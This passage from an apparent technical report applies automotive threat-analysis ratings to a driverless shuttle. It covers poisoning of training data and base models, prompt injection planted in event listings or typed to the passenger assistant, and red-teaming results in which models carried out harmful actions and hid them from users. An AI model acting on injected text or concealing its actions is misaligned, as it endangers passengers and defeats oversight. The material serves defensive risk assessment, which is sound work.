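Path B takes the rating of its easiest variant. It therefore gets 8 points even for a developer who fine-tunes a public model on excellent fleet data, because the attacker can ignore the fleet data. A malicious model file can have the same effect even if the developer never uses the model in a product, because an engineer might load it for a quick comparison on a computer that can write to the image storage. The attacker then has access to that storage without having recruited anyone, and (4, 3, 0, 1, 0) = 8 is a fair rating for that path too. The chance that an engineer picks the file affects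 the success rate, which the assessor should record separately.

Attackers can also influence fleet data from the street, because the shuttles film whatever is there. In the scenario by Dede and colleagues with the "SHOP" signs, an operator introduces the poisoned data by correcting the vehicle in good faith. If such corrections go into the training data without review, an attacker may not need an insider. If the attacker is an expert who spends a few weeks in the street and the developer retrains monthly, the rating would be (4, 6, 0, 4, 0) = 14, or medium.

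### Records that decide between the ratings

The difference between 37 and 8 depends on facts about the developer's supply chain that the assessor can check. Breier and Hou's rule for hardware, which gives no points for resistance without evidence, works well here. So the assessor starts at 8 and raises the values as the developer produces records.

A useful provenance record lists where each image and each set of weights came from, who has changed it since, and its cryptographic hash. The hash is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing hashes with a dataset so that users can detect a picture that was swapped after a website changed owners. However, a hash can't show whether a picture was already poisoned when the dataset's maintainers first recorded it.

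Strict checking also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize or compress their pictures. Carlini and colleagues found that roughly 175 million of LAION-400M's images had changed within about five months of the dataset's release. A developer may therefore be tempted to turn the check off, so the assessor should ask for the log of rejected files as well as the policy.

Similarly, a signature on a pre-trained model shows only that the file comes from the supplier, who may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data. To earn points for the base model, the developer needs the supplier's records of the model's training data and of who could change the weights. A developer that can't get these records can train its own base model on data with good records, but this is expensive.

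Good accuracy on ordinary tests and a clean result from a general backdoor scanner are common kinds of evidence, but neither deserves points. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one percentage point of clean ones on general benchmarks, and most defences did poorly against Jin and colleagues' attack. Automatic screening of the data is also doubtful evidence, since the off-the-shelf tools tested in *Malice in Agentland* did not stop the poison.

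For the shuttle, the records could lead to these ratings:

| What the developer can show | Points | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Full records for its own images, but a base model from a public repository | (4, 3, 0, 1, 0) = 8 | high |
| The same, and the base model has a valid signature and passed a malware scan and a backdoor scan | (4, 3, 0, 1, 0) = 8 | high |
| Full records for images and base model, but an outside contractor labels the images over some weeks and nobody checks its work | (4, 3, 3, 4, 0) = 14 | medium |
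| Full records for images and base model, only a few named staff with write access, a second person who reviews every change, and outside model files loaded only on isolated computers | (17, 3, 7, 10, 0) = 37 | very low |

The contractor's row gets 3 points for knowledge because the developer shares its labelling rules under a non-disclosure agreement. Souly and colleagues also mention contractors as a possible attack route, but note that researchers have studied this route less than the public web.

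The records must be nearly complete to justify the last row. If a developer can trace 99 per cent of a million images, 10,000 remain untraced, ten times as many as Carlini and colleagues replaced in their experiment.

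## Rating natural-language attacks on language models

The first estimate for Path C, (1, 3, 0, 1, 0) = 5, was for an attacker who plants text in an event listing for the shuttle's passenger assistant to read. An easier variant is to board the shuttle and type the text directly into the assistant.

### Why the scale runs out

To misdirect the assistant, a passenger needs a few minutes (0 points) and no special skill, because plain language is enough (0). They can learn what the assistant does by using it (0). Access is unlimited because anyone can buy a ticket and an attack looks much like a question about a connection (0). The only equipment needed is the screen on board or a phone (0). The sum is 0, the lowest possible, and Path C takes this rating because this is the easiest variant.

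Since every sum up to 13 means high feasibility, the developer can make the attack a good deal harder without changing the rating:

| Attacker in Path C | Points | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger who types in plain language | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) = 0 | high |
| The same, but only registered passengers can use the assistant and the operator blocks suspicious accounts | (0, 0, 0, 4, 0) = 4 | high |
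| Expert who needs up to a month to get past strong defences | (4, 6, 0, 0, 0) = 10 | high |
| The same expert, with registration and blocking | (4, 6, 0, 4, 0) = 14 | medium |
| Registered passenger who copies the expert's text | (0, 0, 0, 4, 0) = 4 | high |

Even if an attack takes an expert a month to write, that alone doesn't lower its feasibility rating, because text needs no special equipment and often no inside knowledge. Copying undoes most of what the defences achieve, because a copied text is identical to the original, whereas a printed patch may fail if the printer or the light is different. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 63 nearly identical attacks, all by one person, between them worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

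Other schemes have a similar problem. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) scored 56 attacks on language models with CVSS and three other systems, and the scores hardly varied between attacks. The evidence is limited because three language models did the scoring, with a human check, and averaging their answers may have hidden some real differences.

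The high rating is correct because these attacks are easy to attempt, but it doesn't help a developer choose between two assistants or judge whether a new defence was worth adding.

### How often the attacks succeed

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 language models. The models worked as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios, for example as a medical clerk with access to patient records. In about 1.8 million attempts, participants got a model to break its rules more than 62,000 times, or about 3.4 per cent. The rate per session was higher, at 12.7 per cent, presumably because a session could include several attempts. The session rate was 5.7 per cent for direct prompt injection and 27.1 per cent for indirect. Every model failed at least once on every behaviour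 tested.

The researchers then tried 4,700 selected attacks on 19 models. One attempt produced 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours, and ten attempts produced nearly 100 per cent for most models. All of these attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the figures apply to a follower who has a collection of proven texts.

Dziemian and colleagues later ran a competition on indirect injection only. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user. Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger.

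Developers now publish similar rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Gray Swan, the company behind both competitions, tests models on about 1,800 selected attacks from its 2026 contests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, these attacks succeeded in 0.1 per cent of cases with one attempt per scenario and 1.0 per cent with 15. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5 per cent with 15 attempts, compared with 27.0 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' figures are only roughly comparable because the attacks differed slightly and OpenAI had its safeguards on, while Anthropic had switched off its specific protections against prompt injection.

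Those attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic also reports tests with an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios. The table shows how much the results depend on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported the figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6 from that model's February system card.

| Model and test | Attempts per scenario | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
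|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, fixed attacks | 15 | 1.0% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra, fixed attacks | 15 | not given | 8.5% |
| Fable 5.1, trained attacker, coding | 200 | 38 of 40 scenarios | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, trained attacker, graphical interface | 200 | 2 of 14 scenarios | 2 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, fixed attacks, web browser | 10 | 10 of 110 scenarios | 0 of 110 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

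Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test but did badly with a graphical interface. Fable 5.1 was weaker in coding than with a graphical interface, where it did well. An assessor therefore can't use a rate from one setting for another. The shuttle's assistant is closest to the "tool use" category, where attacks on Fable 5.1 had a success rate of 0.0 per cent with 15 fixed attempts.

A filter for cybersecurity requests also helps explain the coding result. It passed about 64 per cent of the requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack went through that model. None came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. If the shuttle's supplier switches to a cheaper model at busy times, the assessor needs the attack success rate for that model too.

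These figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version in November, ten weeks after the system card for Fable 5.1. An assessor cannot infer a model's resistance to attack from its general ability either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks in the 2026 competition succeeded on 8.5 per cent of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 per cent against Kimi K2.

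### Skilled attackers and planted text

A low success rate does mean more work for the attacker. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, and each success took about 200 on average. Nobody succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted. The participants were competing for $40,000 in prizes, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. An ordinary passenger would presumably need more attempts or give up.

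This work adds few points to the rating. At one attempt a minute, 200 attempts take less than three and a half hours, which scores 0 points for elapsed time. The attack may earn points for expertise, but only if the follower has nothing to copy. When Dziemian and colleagues tried successful attacks on other models, the attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on every other model in the competition. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. A collection of texts that fool weak models is therefore poor evidence that a follower could fool a strong one.

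Indirect injection also requires getting the text to where the model will read it, and the tests leave this step out. In the 2026 competition, the organisers inserted each participant's text into an email, file or web page that the model was about to read. For its browser test, Anthropic chose environments where the model always encountered the attack. An attack on the shuttle works only if the attacker gets a listing published, a passenger asks about events, and the assistant's search picks out that listing. Publishing the listing takes effort and can earn points. The other two conditions mostly lower the chance of success, although an attacker can raise it by posting twenty listings.

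Planted text may still be the more serious threat, because models are worse at resisting it than typed attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05 per cent for direct attacks and 3.77 per cent for indirect ones, and cautions that these are not probabilities of a breach in real use. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21 per cent. For the shuttle, typing takes the least effort, while planting text takes slightly more and probably works more often, but the rating doesn't show this difference because both are rated high.

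### Four ways to restore distinctions

The assessor can start by rating the whole path to the harmful action, not just the model's reply, so that an embarrassing reply doesn't count as an attack on the vehicle. If a passenger gets the assistant to write that the shuttle will now drive to the coast, the shuttle hasn't moved yet. For harm to occur, the assistant has to send a command, the vehicle has to accept it, and the result has to be dangerous at that place and time. Rating the whole path also affects which success rate to use. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts. In about half of those cases, its reply concealed the action well enough to pass the competition's second check, which gives the published 8.5 per cent. The relevant figure for a vehicle is 16 per cent, because an unwanted stop happens whether or not the assistant reports it.

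However, getting a model to take a forbidden action may be no harder than getting it to say something forbidden. In the 2025 competition, indirect injections produced forbidden actions in 36.8 per cent of sessions and forbidden content in 15.9 per cent. Extra points are therefore justified only for obstacles outside the model, such as a check in the vehicle's software. A reply can also cause harm without the assistant sending any command. For example, a frail visitor who believes false directions may get off at the wrong stop in winter.

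Another option, as with the roadside patch, is to record the success rate next to the points, here over a stated number of attempts. This separates a model that fails 1 per cent of the time over 15 attempts from one that fails 50 per cent of the time, although both are rated high. The number of attempts should fit the attack path. A passenger who makes one attempt a minute on a 15-minute ride gets 15 attempts. If 50 passengers a day ask about events and a planted listing stays up for four days, the assistant may read it 200 times. At 0.21 per cent per reading, the chance of at least one success would be about 34 per cent if the readings were independent, but repeated readings of the same text are not independent.

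The record should also give the model version, the setting, the defences and the kind of attacker, because the success rate is hard to interpret without them. Fable 5.1 looks almost immune to fixed attacks over 15 attempts, but the trained attacker beat the system in nearly every coding scenario. Anthropic describes that test as highly permissive, since real attackers don't know the target deployment and may be detected if they keep trying. Hurried readers may look only at the rating, but recording success rates takes little work, and developers need them anyway to find out whether a defence works.

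The assessor can also rate who is able to place text before the model. Unlike a success rate, this depends on the system's configuration, which an engineer can check, and it doesn't change with every new attack. For text that the assistant retrieves, the points might be:

| Source the assistant reads | What the attacker has to do | Points | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public event listings | Post a text, after a few days of trying out wordings | (1, 3, 0, 1, 0) = 5 | high |
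| Listings from approved organisers | Pose as an organiser for some weeks | (4, 3, 0, 4, 0) = 11 | high |
| The operator's own database | Get write access by breaking in or recruiting someone | (4, 3, 3, 10, 0) = 20 | low |

This is the only one of the four approaches that can regularly move a rating out of the high band. However, trusted sources often contain text written by other people. If the operator's staff paste event descriptions from emails into the database, anyone who can send an email can place text there, and the 20 points are no longer justified. The restriction also doesn't cover what passengers type to the assistant, so Path C as a whole stays at 0 as long as typing can cause the same harm.

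Finally, the assessor can accept that feasibility is high and have the developer reduce the impact by limiting what the assistant may do. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that restrict an agent's abilities and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, ranks tool misuse and access control violations as the top risks for AI agents in its AIVSS scoring system. Limiting the assistant works even if the model's resistance is worse than the tests suggested. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

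The argument against a permanent high rating is that safeguards can greatly reduce how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. A developer who gets the same rating either way has less reason to add safeguards. Limiting what an assistant can do also makes it less useful, and asking a person to confirm each action is only a partial substitute. In OpenAI's tests with ambiguous office tasks, a policy telling the model when to ask for approval cut harmful outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Those outcomes resulted from mistakes, not attacks. The policy also consists of instructions to the model, so injected text might cause the model to ignore it, whereas a limit in ordinary program code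 doesn't have this weakness.

For a vehicle, limiting the commands the assistant can issue should determine the design, because the developer can verify such a limit far more reliably than a model's resistance to adversarial text. Whatever the design, the rating should cover the path up to the harmful action. Restricting the assistant's sources is worthwhile where it doesn't need open web text, and attack success rates help in choosing between models and safeguards.

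### Two designs for the shuttle's assistant

Suppose the developer is considering two designs. In the first, the assistant can only request a stop. The vehicle's own software approves or rejects the request, halts only at marked stops, brakes gently and allows one extra stop per trip. In the second, the assistant can also change the route or speed, so it can take a passenger to another hospital entrance or slow down for someone who feels unwell.

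With the first design, a passenger gains almost nothing by typing an attack, because they could ask for a stop openly or press the stop button. Planted text is more concerning because it lets someone who isn't on board delay shuttles all day. The worst result is a late shuttle or a passenger at the wrong stop. The operational impact is moderate, and the safety impact is negligible provided that the assistant's directions also appear on a fixed display that it can't change. Without the limit of one extra stop, the assistant could request a stop every minute and paralyse the hospital's shuttle service.

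With the second design, the same sentences could injure someone. Suppose the shuttle normally slows to 10 km/h at the hospital crossing. If an injected instruction keeps it at 20 km/h, the braking distance rises from about 1.3 metres to about 5, because doubling the speed quadruples the distance. A pedestrian who steps out three metres ahead would be safe at 10 km/h but not at 20. The severity is S3 and the safety impact is severe.

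The developer can keep most of the second design's benefits by adding limits to the vehicle's software. The software would accept only approved routes and enforce a maximum speed for each stretch of road, so the assistant could slow the shuttle down but never speed it up beyond the limit. A successful injection could then still cause detours and delays. To cause the collision, the attacker would also have to defeat the speed limiter, which is a conventional software attack that the assessor rates as a separate path:

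| Design and harm | Easiest attack | Points | Feasibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop requests only: delay | Type to the assistant | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) = 0 | high | moderate |
| Route and speed, no limits: collision | Type to the assistant | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) = 0 | high | severe |
| Route and speed, with limits: detour or delay | Type to the assistant | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) = 0 | high | moderate |
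| Route and speed, with limits: collision | Also break into the vehicle's software and disable the limiter | (4, 6, 7, 10, 0) = 27 | very low | severe |

The attack scores 27 points on the assumption that it takes a month of expert work, confidential design documents and access that is difficult to get. The developer has to support this score with tests that send the limiter every kind of command the assistant can produce, including malformed ones, without using the language model.

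Restricting the sources only partly protects the second design. If the assistant reads only the operator's database, planting text scores 20 points, but a passenger can still type an instruction to drive faster. The developer could instead use two models. One would read event listings and answer questions but have no access to the vehicle, and the other would pass on passengers' requests but never receive text from the web. Planted text could then reach the controls only by misleading a passenger into making the request. An attack typed by a passenger would still score 0, so the second model also needs the limits on route and speed.

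## Combining feasibility with hazard severity

A passenger can delay the shuttle through its assistant with 0 points of effort. Causing a collision the same way takes 27 points once the vehicle's software limits the speed. The second attack is far harder but also far worse, so the developer can't decide which to deal with first from either rating alone. ISO/SAE define risk as a combination of attack feasibility and impact. They let each organisation choose how to combine the two, and give a matrix and a formula as examples.

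### The matrix and the formula

In the matrix, the assessor finds the row for the impact and the column for the feasibility, and reads off a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5. The formula is

R = 1 + I × F

where I is 0 for negligible impact, 1 for moderate, 1.5 for major and 2 for severe, and F is 0 for very low feasibility, 1 for low, 1.5 for medium and 2 for high. The table shows the matrix as Unger and colleagues reproduce it, with the formula's result in brackets where it differs.

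| Impact | Very low | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 (2.5) | 3 |
| Major | 1 | 2 (2.5) | 3 (3.25) | 4 |
| Severe | 2 (1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Risk values are whole numbers, so the organisation has to round the fractions. If it rounds down, the formula agrees with the matrix in 15 of the 16 cells. If it rounds halves up, two cells rise from 2 to 3, the value at which many organisations start reducing risks.

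The only important difference between the two methods is for severe impact at very low feasibility, where the matrix gives 2 and the formula gives 1. Because the formula multiplies by zero, a fatal collision that is very hard to cause gets the same value as an attack that harms nobody. Both values are below 3, so the decision will often be the same, but the collision ends up at the bottom of a list sorted by risk. Setting F to 0.5 for very low feasibility raises the value for severe impact to 2, while the other three cells in the column still round down to 1. An organisation that doesn't want to change the formula should use the matrix for anything that can injure people.

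The published results for ud din and Ahmed's lane-keeping attacks fit the values of I and F given here for severe impact at low and high feasibility. None of their attacks had very low feasibility, so an assessor should check the F value of zero for that rating against the standard.

In the severe row, each level of feasibility changes the risk value by exactly 1, so any disagreement about feasibility produces an equal difference in risk value. For example, *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) uses its own method of rating feasibility and reaches a risk value of 3 for a spoofed Bluetooth signal, while the standard's example has 4. Both values would usually call for action, but a difference between 3 and 2 would usually change whether action is called for.

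As Breier and Hou note, the standard gives the rule that the most feasible attack path determines the risk only as an example. The rule hides progress on the other paths. However hard the developer makes the patch attack, the feasibility rating for a collision at the crossing stays high until the shuttle can also cope with a parked van blocking the camera's view. The assessor should therefore keep a risk value for each path as well as the maximum.

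### From injuries to impact

The safety impact in a TARA comes from the severity classes of ISO 26262. The table also shows the classes of EVITA, a European research project on vehicle security, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe them.

| Severity in HARA | Injuries | Impact in TARA | EVITA, one vehicle | EVITA, several vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | none | negligible | 0 | 0 |
| S1 | light or moderate | moderate | 1 | 2 |
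| S2 | severe, survival probable | major | 2 | 3 |
| S3 | life-threatening or fatal | severe | 3 | 4 |

To use the mapping, an assessor has to decide which injuries an attack would cause. As a proxy for injury severity, ud din and Ahmed used the time the vehicle spent outside its lane, rating less than a second as S2 and anything longer as S3. One of their attacks, which blocked the sensor's messages, kept the vehicle outside its lane for 1.02 seconds. The attack's risk value is 5, but would have been 4 if the vehicle had returned 0.03 seconds earlier.

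The assessor should keep the safety impact separate from the financial, operational and privacy impacts. In *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025) describe a method that adds the four together. Each category gets 0, 1, 10 or 100, and the safety and financial values count ten times as much as the other two, so a severe financial loss scores the same as a death. They attribute this sum to the standard, but according to Abouelnaga and Jakobs, the standard rates each category separately.

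The last two columns of the table matter more for attacks than for accidents. HARA rates the outcome of one hazardous event. Accidental failures in different vehicles seldom coincide, but an attacker can make them coincide. If someone has trained the shuttle's detector to miss people with yellow umbrellas, one rainy morning could cause collisions in every town that runs the shuttle. EVITA would put this backdoor in class 4 and a patch at a single crossing in class 3. The TARA scale ends at severe, so both get the same impact rating. A developer can work around this by recording how many vehicles each attack could affect and, when two risks have the same value, first addressing the one that could affect more vehicles.

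### Controllability without a driver

HARA also accounts for whether anyone could still avert the harm, but the TARA matrix does not. EVITA adds controllability as a third input whenever an attack could injure someone. The scale runs from C1, where an average person's reaction prevents the accident, to C4, where nobody can prevent it. The resulting risk levels run from R0 to R7+, which denotes safety hazards unlikely to be acceptable. In Abouelnaga and Jakobs' example, an attacker tampers with roadside equipment so that drivers receive false speed limits. The financial harm and the injuries are both in class 2, and the feasibility is the highest possible. The financial risk is R4, but the safety risk is R5 because controllability is C2 rather than C1.

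Controllability ratings from HARA must be converted before they are used in EVITA. The ISO 26262 scale ends at C3, which includes hazards that nobody can control. EVITA rates those hazards C4, so the shuttle's C3 becomes a C4.

Benyahya and colleagues discuss two other ways to account for controllability. TARA+ counts the driver's control as part of the impact, which works only if there is a driver. Their own method adds the level of automation to the five feasibility factors, so an attack counts as easier if no human can step in. This confuses effort with harm, because an adversarial patch takes the same work to make whether or not someone in the car can brake. Having someone who can brake only makes an injury less likely.

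A remote operator would hardly improve the shuttle's controllability. At 20 km/h, the shuttle covers more than 8 metres in the 1.5 seconds a person might need to react, and the operator would get no warning about a pedestrian the shuttle had failed to detect.

### Why feasibility can't replace exposure

Attack feasibility does not fit HARA's exposure rating, although exposure is the part of HARA most like a probability and using it for feasibility would allow one procedure instead of two. Exposure is usually a share of operating time. E4 means that the vehicle is in the situation more than 10 per cent of the time, and E2 means less than 1 per cent. No feasibility rating corresponds to a share of time, because an attack that anyone could carry out may never happen.

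Attackers also choose the situation. If the patch works best in low evening sun, they will use it then, so the shuttle's low exposure to that situation does not protect anyone.

The worst consequence would be weaker protection against accidents. ISO 26262 requires ASIL D for severity S3, controllability C3 and exposure E4, but only ASIL A if exposure is E1. If an assessor entered very low feasibility as E1, the requirement for the pedestrian detector would fall from D to A, even though the detector can miss people without any attacker. High feasibility couldn't raise the requirement, which is already at D, the highest level.

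Pavlitska and colleagues avoid this mistake by running the two procedures side by side. Their six-step workflow starts from a shared definition of the item, but each procedure keeps its own rating. They applied the workflow to five weaknesses of neural networks in camera perception: poor generalisation, high computing demands, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness.

Adversarial inputs come under robustness. In the HARA, they lead to the safety goal that perception should withstand manipulated inputs. The TARA has three entries for them:

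| Threat | Feasibility | Risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted object placed in the scene | medium: physical access | high | robust training, detection |
| Manipulated images in the training data | high: easy injection | high | monitoring of dataset integrity |
| Sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road | medium: physical proximity | high | physical robustness, adversarial training |

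The ratings are deliberately qualitative, and the risk levels are words instead of values from 1 to 5. If all three attacks can cause a fatal crash, the matrix would give the manipulated images a 5 and the other two attacks a 4, but the worded levels don't show this difference.

The workflow is mainly useful for showing where one measure improves both safety and security. For the shuttle, a second type of sensor would help with adversarial patches as well as with people the camera misses in the dark. The safety and security analyses still need different evidence, because thousands of kilometres of ordinary driving provide little evidence of how the detector would perform against a patch designed to fool it.

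### Credit for detecting an attack

With the evasion factor that ud din and Ahmed add to account for detection, the formula becomes

R = 1 + I × F × E

where E is the share of readings during the attack on which the most effective monitor raises no alarm. These are their results for attacks that pushed a simulated vehicle out of its lane:

| What the attacker does to the sensor readings | Furthest off course | E | Risk without E | Risk with E |
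|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifies them gradually, using recorded traffic | 1.25 m | 0.98 | 5 | 4.91 |
| Falsifies them gradually, using design data | 1.25 m | 0.98 | 3 | 2.96 |
| Freezes them at one value | 63.95 m | 0.34 | 5 | 2.35 |
| Replays old ones | 23.17 m | 0.21 | 5 | 1.83 |
| Sends random ones | 24.88 m | 0.00 | 5 | 1.01 |
| Blocks them | 1.02 m | 0.00 | 5 | 1.00 |

The new formula separates stealthy attacks from crude ones, but it gives detected attacks a lower risk score even when nothing stops the harm. Random readings set off alarms almost continuously, yet the vehicle still spent 9 seconds outside its lane because the monitors had no control over it. A risk of 1.01 is far too low for an attack that sends a vehicle 25 metres off course.

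A shuttle couldn't operate if it braked at every alarm. The simulation had a reading every millisecond, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means about ten false alarms a second. The shuttle would need a stricter rule, such as braking when a third of the readings in half a second cause alarms. The assessor then needs to know whether the shuttle stops in time, which E doesn't measure.

The ordinary matrix can account for detection without an extra factor. If tests show that an alarm stops the shuttle safely before it leaves its lane, the attack causes a delay instead of a collision. The impact falls from severe to moderate, and at high feasibility the risk falls from 5 to 3. Without such tests, the risk stays at 5. The rating of 3 also covers people who trigger the alarm on purpose to stop the shuttle.

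The chance of detection shouldn't affect the feasibility rating either, unless the attacker has to do extra work to avoid it. Pavlitska and colleagues rated an attack using unrealistically shaped objects as low in feasibility because it is "detectable if monitored". But the developer determines whether anyone monitors for such objects, and placing one in the road takes the same effort either way.

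### Treating ranks as numbers

Impact and feasibility ratings are ordinal, so they rank attacks without measuring the distances between them. To multiply the ratings, someone has to make up those distances. A severe impact counts twice as much as a moderate one in the standard's formula, but a hundred times as much on the scale that Benyahya and colleagues describe.

The numbers assigned to impact levels can change which risk ranks first. For example, a delay that is easy to cause may have moderate impact and high feasibility, while a collision that is hard to cause has severe impact and low feasibility. With the standard's numbers, the products are 1 × 2 and 2 × 1, so the two risks are equal. If a severe impact counts as 100 instead of 2, the products are 2 and 100, and the collision ranks first. No measurement shows which ratio of severe to moderate impact is right, and decimals such as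 those in 4.91 suggest more precision than the inputs have.

The matrix contains the same arbitrary choices as a formula, since it also gives both the easy delay and the difficult collision a 3. Yang and colleagues set their threshold for penetration testing at about this level, and list three combinations at the boundary: moderate impact with high feasibility, major with medium, and severe with low. But people can see and dispute each cell of a matrix separately, whereas changing one number in the formula changes a whole row or column.

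The ratings support ranking one attack at least as high as another only if it is at least as harmful and at least as feasible. If one attack is more harmful and the other more feasible, their order is a policy decision. The assessor should therefore report both ratings with the combined score, as in "severe, low: 3", so that whoever makes the decision can see which ratings produced the 3.

### Telling a supplier how hard an attack should be

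Once a developer has decided to reduce a risk, it has to specify how much protection is enough. ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a planned supplement to the standard, introduces targeted attack feasibility (TAF) to specify this. *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS, & PWI 8477 V&V* (Krzeszewski, 2024) defines TAF as the attack feasibility that should remain after countermeasures, so that the residual risk is acceptable. TAF 1 means medium feasibility, TAF 2 low and TAF 3 very low.

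The matrix shows which target a developer needs. For a severe impact, TAF 1, 2 and 3 leave risks of 4, 3 and 2 respectively, so getting the risk below 3 requires TAF 3. TAF 2 is enough for a major impact, and TAF 1 is enough for a moderate one.

*Overview of PAS 8475* (Lightman, 2025) gives the example of a customer developing a system in which a secure gateway protects a component. The customer orders the component from a supplier and specifies TAF 1 for its communication path. The supplier is free to choose the protection, and the customer doesn't have to reveal the design of the whole system.

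One weakness of this arrangement for a learned component is that the customer and the supplier may rate feasibility differently. *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023) reports that most automotive companies use their own adaptations of TARA. If the shuttle's developer demanded TAF 3 against roadside patches, a supplier that rates only the attack vector could classify the patch as a physical attack and meet the target without doing anything. Grimm and colleagues recommend that companies that share results agree on the method in their contract. The shuttle's contract should specify the points method and the attackers to consider.

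The supplier also sees only part of the attack path, so the developer still has to test the complete shuttle, whatever the supplier promises.

Some targets cannot be met. Typing an instruction to the assistant scores 0 points, and even TAF 1 would require 14. Krzeszewski notes that a treatment can also reduce the impact, which is the practical option for the assistant.

PAS 8475 has taken longer than planned. The project started in November 2022, and in December 2024 Krzeszewski expected publication in October 2025. A year later, Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected it in the first quarter of 2026. DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute, lists a draft dated July 2026. Wooderson also expected TAF to appear only in an informative annex, so companies would not have to use it. TAF may become more important later,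 because Krzeszewski says the second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 will build on this work. He expected that edition to take at least three years from 2026.

### Whether low feasibility can excuse a fatal hazard

An organisation that reduces only risks rated 3 or higher does not have to act on a fatal hazard if the attack's feasibility is rated very low. The argument for this is that budgets are limited and safety engineers make similar allowances. For example, ISO 26262 requires no ASIL for a potentially fatal hazard if the situation is very rare and people can easily control it.

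The comparison is flawed because the sun will be as low over the crossing in ten years as it is today, while a very low feasibility rating depends on what attackers can't do yet. The rating is also less certain. Without the supplier's evaluation summary, the risk of Breier and Hou's key-extraction attack rises from 2 to 5. In Unger and colleagues' account of the standard, accepting a risk is an option when impact and feasibility are both low, and the impact of a fatal hazard is not low.

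PAS 8475 partly separates the two questions. It also covers cybersecurity assurance levels, which determine how thoroughly a team has to develop and test a product. According to *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025), the level depends on the impact and the attack vector, but not on the feasibility rating. Lightman explains that the level should rest on stable factors because risk can change over time. At the highest of the three levels, Wooderson's proposal requires assessors to be as independent as for ASIL D. A team therefore can't justify less careful work on a fatal hazard by arguing that the attack takes too long. But it might still justify it by classifying a roadside patch as a physical attack, because the level depends on the attack vector.

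For hazards rated S3, a risk of 2 should therefore stand only if the very low feasibility rating is supported by the evidence Breier and Hou call for. When an organisation retains a risk based on assumptions, it has to record its reasons as a cybersecurity claim, which it can monitor. The safety requirements from the HARA apply in any case.

### The shuttle's risks and decisions

Suppose the shuttle's developer reduces every risk of 3 or more unless it can justify an exception, and applies this rule to fatal hazards. The matrix then gives:

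| Attack path and harm | Points | Feasibility | Impact | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: parked van hides the crossing, collision | 1 | high | severe | 5 | Reduce: slow down wherever something blocks the view |
| A: patch made on a substitute, collision | 5 | high | severe | 5 | Reduce: add an emergency brake that doesn't rely on the camera |
| A: the same, if tests show that the patch needs tuning on a real shuttle | 18 | medium | severe | 4 | Reduce: the tests alone are not enough |
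| B: public images or base model, collision | 8 | high | severe | 5 | Avoid: use only material with full records |
| B: contractor labels images unchecked, collision | 14 | medium | severe | 4 | Reduce: have a second person check the labels |
| B: full records and strict access control, collision | 37 | very low | severe | 2 | Retain, with a claim and monitoring |
| C: assistant controls route and speed without limits, collision | 0 | high | severe | 5 | Avoid: reject this design |
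| C: the same with limits in the vehicle's software, collision | 27 | very low | severe | 2 | Retain, with a claim and tests of the limiter |
| C: misdirected assistant, delay or detour | 0 | high | moderate | 3 | Retain as an exception: cap extra stops and watch for unusual patterns |

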